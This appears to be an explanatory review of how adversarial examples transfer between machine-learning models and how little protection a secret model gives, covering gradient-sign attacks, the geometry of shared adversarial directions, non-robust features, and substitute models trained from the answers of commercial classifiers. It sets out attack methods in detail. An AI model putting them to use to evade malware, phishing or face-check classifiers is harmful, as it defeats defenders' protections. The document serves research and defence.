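# Transfer of adversarial examples between models, and how much protection a secret model gives

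## Adversarial examples, attacker access and the measurement of transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model handle it wrongly, usually with little or no change visible to a person. For example, a spammer might pad a message with harmless words until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might imperceptibly shift the colours in a photograph until an image classifier mislabels it. Using such inputs against a trained model in operation is called an evasion attack, as opposed to tampering with the model's training data.

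An adversarial example made to fool one model will often transfer, meaning that it also fools another model its maker has never seen, even when the two models differ in design and learned from different data. An attacker who cannot inspect a secret model can therefore build the attack on a model they can inspect, then use it against the secret one. How much protection secrecy gives depends largely on how often the attack still works.

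Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the definition that most work on images follows. Take a classifier $f$ and an ordinary input $x$ with the correct label $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$. The result, $x + \delta$, is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon.$$

The number $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually measure $\delta$ by its largest entry, so a budget of 8/255 means that no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, moves by more than 8 steps. The limit is meant to keep the right answer the same. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a picture of a gibbon. Other fields need other limits. For example, a malicious program has to stay malicious, but the number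 of bytes its author adds may not matter.

The best-known adversarial example is a altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original photograph correctly. After a change of about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with high confidence.

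### Weights, queries, or neither

An attacker who has the weights of the target model (the model they want to fool) can mount a white-box attack. From the weights they can compute a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

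where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the error that training tries to reduce. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction does harm.

To explain why such small changes are enough, they start with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attack changes each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ and the weights have average size $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, and even a small colour photograph has over 100,000 values. They tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, a type of neural network, misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits, which people could still read easily. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps and bring the result back within the budget after each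 one.

An attacker without the weights may still be able to send inputs to the target and read its answers. This is a query-based attack, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates two versions of it. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label changes. Both versions require queries, which the target's owner can count.

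An attacker with neither the weights nor a useful supply of queries has to use a transfer attack. They run a white-box attack on a surrogate model they can inspect, then submit the result to the target. The surrogate may be a public model, several public models, or one the attacker has trained. Some attackers train it on the target's answers, which takes queries, so query attacks and transfer attacks overlap. NIST also uses the term "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as knowledge of the target's architecture or of data similar to its training data. Such knowledge helps them choose a surrogate.

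Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that withstands every attacker who has its weights also withstands attackers who lack them, but the reverse does not follow. They therefore ask defenders to test against white-box attacks even if they never intend to release the weights.

### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. The rate depends heavily on several choices that this definition leaves open. In a hypothetical example, an attacker uses a surrogate to alter 1,000 photographs and submits them to a target that labelled 900 of the originals correctly.

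| Perturbation budget | What counts as success | Inputs counted | Successes | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | any wrong label | all 1,000 | 280 | 28% |
| 4/255 | any wrong label | the 900 the target had right | 180 | 20% |
| 4/255 | one chosen wrong label | the 900 the target had right | 18 | 2% |
| 16/255 | any wrong label | all 1,000 | 640 | 64% |
| 16/255 | any wrong label | the 900 the target had right | 540 | 60% |
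| 16/255 | one chosen wrong label | the 900 the target had right | 72 | 8% |

The transfer rate ranges from 2 to 64 percent across the rows, although the two models are the same throughout. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, which is much harder to transfer. A report of "successful transfer" is close to useless if it doesn't specify which kind of attack was used. The first row also counts as successes 100 photographs that the target would have got wrong anyway. Counted this way, a model that mislabels 40 percent of ordinary photographs would show a "transfer rate" of about 40 percent even if the attacker did nothing. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly.

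*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, states that a larger budget $\epsilon$ makes a wrong answer more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to spot.

The table leaves out a further choice, which is whether to count only the examples that fool the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the most popular measure as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. Suppose that in the second row the attack had fooled the surrogate on only 450 of the 900 photographs, and that all 180 successes were among these. The rate would then be 40 percent instead of 20. Both figures are legitimate. The higher one is the success rate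 of an attacker who first tests each example on the surrogate and discards those that fail, as any sensible attacker would.

A low rate may also mean only that the attack was weak. Researchers usually report a defended model's adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly. It is generally too hard to find the exact worst input within the budget, so the figure holds only for the attacks tried, and a better attack can lower it.

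### The first observations of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they transfer between models. They searched for the smallest change to an input that made a given model output a wrong label, then tested the altered MNIST digits on other models. Across six small models, the error rate on examples made for a different model ranged from 2 to 87.1 percent. The examples that transferred best tended to have larger changes, so these rates are a poor guide to which models resemble each other.

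A second experiment controlled for the training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves with no image in common and made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half. These fooled a network of a different shape trained on the same half 26.2 percent of the time, but a network of the same shape trained on the other half only 5.9 percent of the time. The 5.9 percent is a weak result, since that network also misread 2.1 percent of unaltered digits and 2.4 percent of digits with random noise of similar strength. When the researchers enlarged the changes from a typical size of 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98 and 43 percent, while random noise of the new size still produced under 3 percent errors. Adversarial examples therefore did transfer between models with no training image in common, but the rate depended heavily on the size of the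 changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that models also tend to make the same mistake. They made adversarial examples using a maxout network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would produce agreement about 11 percent of the time, though the fair baseline is somewhat higher because some digits are easier to confuse than others. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the agreement to different models learning similar, largely linear functions from the same task.

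They also made adversarial training practical. This defence generates adversarial examples against the current model throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. By giving ordinary and attacked digits equal weight, they cut the maxout network's error on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and NIST describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. On MNIST, however, error on ordinary digits fell slightly. Training also takes much more computation, because the attack has to be rerun as the model changes.

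Adversarial examples still transferred in both directions after adversarial training. Examples made on the undefended network fooled the hardened one 19.6 percent of the time, and examples made on the hardened network fooled the undefended one 40.9 percent of the time. The 19.6 percent is slightly higher than the 17.9 percent that the same attack achieved using the hardened network's own weights. The gap is small, but it is consistent with gradient masking, a problem that later researchers found in early adversarial training, according to Wiyatno and colleagues. In gradient masking, the model's gradients stop pointing to its weak spots, but the weak spots remain. An attacker can then do better by working on a surrogate, even with access to the target's weights.

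### The dispute over secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how this became the settled view in computer security. Cryptographers can follow this principle because only the key has to stay secret. If the key leaks, they can quickly generate another, and what the enemy learned about the old key doesn't help against the new one.

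It is hard to say what part of a classifier would correspond to a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues say that anything a defender keeps secret must be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. A model's weights meet neither condition well. Replacing them requires retraining, and the experiment with the two halves of MNIST suggests that the new model may share many of the old one's weaknesses, so an attack on the leaked model could still work on its replacement. Extraction is also a risk, because every answer from a deployed model reveals something about it. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) concludes that keeping the design secret gains a defender little, because an attacker can build a substitute from the target's answers, and attacks on the substitute are likely to work on the original.

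One response is to give the model a key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier with a secret block, and assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, has the training data and can observe the outputs, but lacks the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is known. An ordinary secret model has no such key, and Hall and colleagues add that owners who rely on secrecy get a false sense of security and lose the outsiders who would have found their mistakes.

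Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, disputes an assumption underlying the principle. Shannon assumed an enemy with unlimited computing power. Modern cryptography began when Diffie and Hellman dropped that assumption and required only that a cipher take too much computation to break. But cryptographers kept the equally unrealistic assumption that if an algorithm that breaks the system exists, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic argues that real attackers have limited skill as well as limited computers, and that a theory of security should be able to account for both. On this view, a secret that an attacker can eventually work around still has value if doing so takes a long time, just as a cipher has value even though unlimited computing power would break it.

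Hall and colleagues, who criticize reliance on obscurity, concede that attackers may find a system harder to break if the defender builds in the best known protections and then also hides the design. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) interprets Kerckhoffs's principle as forbidding only *sole* reliance on secrecy. It proposes hiding which input features matter to the classifier, so that attackers fake only some of them and can be detected from the rest.

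There is little evidence about how attackers behave, and it can support either side. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradients or optimisation. This supports Pavlovic's picture of attackers with limited means. But blurring a logo requires neither a model's weights nor a surrogate, so hiding the weights would not have slowed these attackers.

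The protection a secret model gives depends on the number of attempts an attacker gets as well as on the transfer rate. Suppose one altered input in five fools the secret target. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten of them would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent. A phisher can easily put up ten pages, but someone trying to get past a face check that locks the account after one failure has a single attempt, with a 20 percent chance of success. Attempts are seldom independent, because ten variants of one image made with the same surrogate tend to succeed or fail together, so the phisher's real chance lies somewhere between 20 and 89 percent.

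## Experiments on why adversarial examples transfer

An attack built on a surrogate model fools the target when the change to the input that raises the surrogate's error also raises the target's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) expressed this as a formula that separates how fragile the target is from how closely the surrogate resembles it. Secrecy doesn't make a model less fragile, but it makes the attacker depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

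### The size and angle of the gradients

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's error, or loss, at an input $x$, and let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. A small change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta \cdot g$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The attacker doesn't know $g$, so they choose the $\delta$ that does the most harm to the surrogate. If the budget $\epsilon$ limits the ordinary (Euclidean) length of $\delta$, the best choice is a step of full length along $\hat g$:

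$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|}.$$

The same step raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. An attacker who has the target's weights can make $\theta$ zero and get the full $\epsilon\|g\|$. An attacker without them needs a budget $1/\cos\theta$ times as large for the same effect. As long as the approximation holds, that factor is all the protection secrecy gives against an attacker who relies on this surrogate.

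The approximation treats the loss as linear near $x$. This is reasonable for small changes to the input and for smooth models, but poor for large changes when the model's loss curves sharply. If the budget instead limits the largest entry of $\delta$, the best step is the one given by the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate. Each pixel's change then helps the attack if the surrogate's and target's gradients have the same sign there, and hurts it if they don't.

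A small example shows how much the angle matters. Suppose the target computes the score $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The input $(0.2, 0.1)$ scores 1.0, so the target correctly answers "yes". If the loss is minus the score, its gradient has size 5. The attacker has a budget of 0.25 and may have one of two surrogates, both of which also answer "yes" to this input.

| Attack computed on | Weights | Cosine with target | Change to the input | Target's new score | Target fooled? |
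|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the target itself | (3, 4) | 1 | (−0.15, −0.20) | −0.25 | yes |
| surrogate A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (−0.20, −0.15) | −0.20 | yes |
| surrogate B | (1.5, −0.8) | 0.15 | (−0.22, +0.12) | 0.81 | no |

The attack on surrogate B fools surrogate B, whose score falls from 0.22 to about −0.2. But surrogate B's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's, so the target's score drops by only 0.19. To fool the target, the attacker would need a budget of about 1.31 using surrogate B, compared with 0.21 using surrogate A and 0.20 using the target's own weights.

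All three models also answer "no" to the mirror-image input, $(-0.2, -0.1)$. If the real data clustered tightly around these two points, all three would be perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the angle between two models' gradients. We need experiments to find out whether real data determine it.

### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues proposed three measures, each averaged over many inputs. Two come from the formula: the size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|$, and gradient alignment, $\cos\theta$. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given input changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples from the same source. A real attack climbs the surrogate's loss in many steps and may end on a peak that exists only because of the particular training sample. The target is unlikely to have a peak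 in the same place.

They first tested the measures on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, never queried the target, and repeated each experiment ten times. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained a complex and a simple version of each type. The simple version usually had stronger regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the model's function smooth.

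The results supported all three measures. For every type of classifier that has gradients, the simple version had smaller gradients than the complex one and withstood white-box attacks better. This comparison works only within a type, since the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients of any model but wasn't the most vulnerable. As the formula predicts, gradient alignment correlated significantly with the damage from a transfer attack divided by the damage from a white-box attack. Attacks made on surrogates with less variable losses transferred better, so simple surrogates generally beat complex ones. This remained true when the attacker trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data.

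The main findings held on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps in which the classifier looks for malware. To keep a malicious app working, the attacker could only add features to it, and at most 30 out of 5,000. Random forests have no gradients, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, and their robustness differed between the two datasets. On digits, small changes computed on most surrogates could fool them. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much more robust on malware, where the attack changed only a few features.

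An attacker can't calculate how well a surrogate aligns with a secret target, because that requires the target's gradient. They can still choose a simple, strongly regularised surrogate, which on average aligns better with other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks also transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones. Some researchers expect an attack to transfer better if it ends on a flat part of the surrogate's loss, where small differences between models matter less, but *RobustBlack* (2024) describes the results on flatness as conflicting.

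### Directions that two models share

The formula doesn't explain why independently trained models should have similar gradients. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) investigated this by measuring how many different ways there are to fool a model and how many of them also fool a second model.

Their method looks for changes to one input that are perpendicular to each other and all fool the model. It relies on a geometric fact. Suppose that fooling the model takes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the rise in loss that the full budget could produce. In an input with $d$ dimensions, the largest number of perpendicular changes that each produce the required rise is

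$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right\}.$$

If a fifth of the maximum rise is enough, for example, there are 25 such directions. Each is only slightly aligned with the gradient, but the budget is large enough for that to suffice. This also explains how an attack using a surrogate with a poorly aligned gradient can still succeed when the budget is large.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with changes of length up to 5. On average they found 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. The estimate that the shared adversarial space has about 25 dimensions comes from the second figure. Random changes of length 5 drawn from the space that the directions span fooled the first network 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent, so the space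 has few gaps.

The number 25 depends on the budget and the architecture, even on MNIST. By the formula for $k$, doubling the budget should roughly quadruple the number of directions on the attacked model, until that number reaches the dimension of the input. With two convolutional networks, the standard design for images, Tramèr and colleagues found 15.18 directions on the first network, and only 2.24 of them transferred. Random changes drawn from the spanned space still fooled the second network 63 percent of the time.

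They then measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, which are the places where a model's answer changes. Starting from ordinary inputs, they moved in a straight line until each model changed its answer, and compared the distances for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary, even in random directions. An attack that goes a little past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too.

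Adversarial training did little to change this. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network through an undefended one, the average gap between the boundaries rose from 0.32 to 0.63. A change of size 1.64 was needed to cross the surrogate's boundary, so about 2.27 was enough to cross both, well within the budget of 5. The same geometry fits the early MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, in which moderately larger changes transferred far more often. Attackers who stop as soon as they fool the surrogate are therefore much less likely to fool the target than those who make a larger change.

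Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no surrogate. They computed the average MNIST image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted each input in the direction from its own digit's average to the other digit's average. A person could still read the altered digits, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
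| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They could prove why this works for linear and quadratic models. Any such model that is accurate on this task must put substantial weight on the difference between the averages, so the shift will fool it on some inputs. Hiding such a model would give little protection, since an attacker can compute the averages from any similar collection of digits. The proof doesn't cover the convolutional network, which resisted the shift best.

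### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute transfer to the data. A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the label, including patterns that people don't notice. For example, the cats in a set of photographs might tend to have a faint fur texture that the dogs lack. The texture would be real evidence about the label, but an attacker could erase or reverse it with an invisible change. If models trained separately on such photographs all learn to use the texture, the same change will fool all of them.

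To make this precise, they call any function $f$ from inputs to numbers a feature, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change the budget allows,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

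A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but an attacker can alter the input so that the feature points to a wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so nothing in it keeps a model from relying on such features.

In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on images that look mislabelled. They started with a standard classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly until the classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the classifier now took for a cat was labelled a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

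In one version of the experiment, they chose the wrong class at random for each image, and the new model reached 63.3 percent accuracy. In a second version, they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so every dog was labelled a cat. A model that learned the visible shapes from this set would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new model scored 43.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a model trained on the original data. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, accuracy was 87.9 percent in the first version and 64.4 percent in the second. The small alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

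The experiment is more convincing when the wrong labels are consistent, such as labeling every dog as a cat, than when they are random. Goh (2019) showed that with random labels, a model can get a small amount of its accuracy from visible features that the attack shifted slightly towards the new label. When the labels are consistent, visible features point firmly to the wrong answer, so they can't account for the result.

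Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, building a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images, although the training included no attacks. This suggests that much of the fragility comes from the data and not from the training method alone.

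To connect these features to transfer, they trained five architectures on the consistently mislabelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is consistent with transfer coming from shared fragile features. But five architectures is a small sample, and some of them may simply resemble ResNet-50 in many ways at once.

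Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples designed not to transfer, and models trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs". These bugs help explain why some attacks that succeed on the surrogate fail on all other models.

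### Whether accurate models must share weaknesses

The formula from Demontis and colleagues is compatible with any amount of transfer, because the cosine can take any value. Ilyas and colleagues make the stronger prediction that models trained on independent samples from the same source are likely to learn similar fragile features, and so to share weaknesses. The strongest claim, which Tramèr and colleagues stated in order to test it, is that attacks will transfer between any two models that are accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples. If this were true in general, secrecy could never do much to protect a vulnerable model.

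An experiment on images of 3s and 7s showed that two models can both be vulnerable to small changes without attacks transferring between them. On the ordinary images, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60 percent of the time. Adding a signal to two pixels in the centre of every image stopped the transfer. The two pixels had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two pixels, while a linear model can't use the signal and still relies on the digit's strokes. Both models remained vulnerable, but changes to the strokes fooled only the linear model, and changes to the signs of the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

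This result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. The signal in the centre pixels is itself a predictive, fragile feature, and transfer fails because only one of the models can learn it. If the data contain several predictive features, an owner could in principle have an accurate secret model that relies on one that public surrogates ignore, so the surrogates wouldn't help an attacker. But Tramèr and colleagues built their feature by hand and left open whether any real dataset has one like it. An attacker who learned which feature the target used could also fool both models by combining the changes that fool each one.

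Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found another way for accurate models to have separate weaknesses. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it represents them as directions that aren't all perpendicular, which is called superposition. Changing the evidence for one concept then slightly changes the scores for others, and an attacker can combine many of these small changes.

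One experiment used small linear networks. Each had to name the class with the most evidence in its input, but had to represent that evidence with fewer internal numbers than there were classes, for example 10 numbers for 30 classes. The networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. Attacks on them closely matched the theoretically best direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. That match is unsurprising, because in a linear network the best direction for raising one class's score over another's is the gradient of the difference between the scores. The more informative result is that transfer between networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as their internal arrangements became more alike.

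According to Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the training data push networks towards similar arrangements. This is one way the data could produce the aligned gradients in the formula from Demontis and colleagues. It also means two models can solve the same task while sharing few weaknesses, at least in a setting this artificial. Ordinary networks show some evidence of interference too. Stevinson and colleagues report that attacks on image classifiers have the structure they predicted, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference in ordinary models as in robust ones.

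Similar internals aren't necessary for transfer, however. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function, but the internal coordinates of one are rotated relative to the other's, and its last layer compensates for the rotation. Any change to the input affects both networks identically, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly. But when the same change is made directly to the internal numbers of both networks, its effect on the second, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between the first network's output weights and a rotated copy of them. With $H$ internal dimensions and a random rotation, the typical size of this cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 0.035 for 512 dimensions.

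Gupta and colleagues checked this on ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Attacks on the images worked nearly as well on new copies as on the copies they were built on. Attacks on internal layers worked on the original copies but mostly failed on new ones. Hiding a network's internal workings therefore gives little protection if a public network computes nearly the same function. Internal similarity can still be a useful warning sign, because *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) and *AnchorRep* (2026) link it to the transfer of attacks between language models.

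### Overlap in training data and classes

Even if transfer comes from the data, the experiments give little reason to think that an owner can prevent it by keeping the training data private. Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and their targets on separate sets of images, and the attacks still transferred. This fits the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, in which fragile features belong to the source of the data and appear in any large sample from it.

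In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more systematically. They objected that most transfer research gives the attacker the target's exact training data and list of classes, which few real attackers would have. In one of their examples, a hospital system judges a patient's pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs could collect photographs of faces and train a surrogate, but couldn't query the hospital's model and wouldn't know which categories of pain it uses.

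Richards and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, varying the share of classes and the share of training images that the two had in common. They trained every model on half of the available data to keep the amount fixed. They measured success by how far the attack lowered the target's accuracy on the shared classes, averaged over five runs. The correlations between overlap and success varied widely between datasets, and two were negative, although one would expect success to rise with both kinds of overlap.

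| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks tended to do better when the two models shared fewer training images. On CIFAR-100, a very similar collection with 100 classes, the opposite was true. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for the reversals. Part of the irregularity may come from the measure, because when the models share very few classes, the result depends heavily on which classes those are. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results did vary more from run to run when the models shared fewer classes. That uncertainty is a disadvantage for an attacker who has only one attempt, even if the average success rate is high.

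They also tried adversarial training on both the surrogate and the target. This usually made the target less accurate under attack, by up to 5.9 percentage points, and the drop was larger when the models shared fewer classes. They suggest that adversarial training prepared the target only for attacks based on its own classes. They used a fast, one-step form, so stronger forms might do better.

An attacker can remove much of the uncertainty about classes. Richards and colleagues modified the attack so that it repeatedly hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and averages the resulting changes. This keeps the attack from depending on one easily confused class that the target may not have. With this method, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose with the share of data the models had in common, as one would expect.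 In trial runs on ImageNet, the method used three to five times as many GPU hours as the ordinary attack. A secret list of classes therefore protects a model mainly against attackers who don't know this method or lack the computing power for it.

In all of these experiments, the two models were trained on images from the same collection, even when they had no image in common. A company's private photographs might differ from public ones in ways that splitting one collection can't reproduce, and keeping the model secret could then give more protection than these experiments suggest.

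Even with a good surrogate, an attacker knows only roughly how often an attack will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici (2021) found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen target.

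## Substitute models used against commercial image classifiers

An attacker who can query a secret model can train another model on its outputs, rather than rely on a public model being similar enough. Researchers usually call the newly trained model a substitute model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reported the first such attack on a neural network running on a company's servers. The attack used only the label the network returned for each input and assumed no knowledge of its design or weights.

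### Training a copy from the target's answers

Random inputs turned out to be useless for this. Substitutes that the researchers trained on random noise, with labels from the target, failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target handles. The method that worked starts from a few realistic images:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit, and queries the target for their labels.
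2. They train the substitute on the labelled images.
3. From each image they make a new one, by taking a small step in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly.
4. They query the target for the labels of the new images, add these to the set, and return to step 2.

The new image in step 3 is

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $O(x)$ is the label the target gave to $x$, $F_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is the size of the step. The calculation is almost the same as in the fast gradient sign method, but its purpose here is to find training images that reveal where the target's decision boundaries lie. The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images grow to 6,400 after six rounds, at a cost of one query each. The finished substitute then serves as the surrogate in an ordinary transfer attack.

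Papernot and colleagues attacked a service from MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later they had access to a classifier with 94.97 percent accuracy. Starting from 150 other MNIST digits, they trained a substitute with only 81.20 percent accuracy. Even so, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 percent of the adversarial examples they made using the substitute. In a second run, they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. This substitute had only 67 percent accuracy, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72 percent of the adversarial examples made with it. The second run took 6,400 queries, which is 100 doubled six times. With the same doubling from 150, the first run would have taken 9,600.

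A poor copy was therefore good enough, and making one takes relatively few queries. Papernot and colleagues compare their method with an earlier attack that needed 108,200 queries to recover the exact weights of a network with only 2,225 parameters.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, applied the method to similar services from Amazon and Google. They also tried logistic regression, a much simpler model, as the substitute. In each round after the third, they made new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones, which reduced the number of queries over six rounds from 6,400 to $100 \cdot 2^3 + 3 \cdot 400 = 2{,}000$. In the same runs they periodically reversed the direction of the step, which made the substitutes more accurate. The table shows the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misread.

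| Service | Substitute | 800 queries | 2,000 queries, refined method | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | neural network | 87.44% | 95.68% | 96.78% |
| Amazon | logistic regression | 96.19% | 95.83% | 96.43% |
| Google | neural network | 84.50% | 91.57% | 97.17% |
| Google | logistic regression | 88.94% | 97.72% | 92.05% |

Both services misread about 8 percent of ordinary digits, so the rates include some errors that would have happened without an attack, but the rates are so high that this hardly matters. A cap on queries would have had to be well below 800 to make much difference.

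### Why the three services were easy targets

MetaMind, Amazon and Google kept the weights secret, but the researchers had supplied the training data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this experiment, the Prediction API, was meant for customers' own data, unlike Cloud Vision, a finished product that Google trained on large amounts of its own images. The attack did not use the uploaded digits to train the substitute, and the trackpad digits show that the starting images needn't come from MNIST. But the attackers knew the target's task, its ten possible answers and what a typical input looked like.

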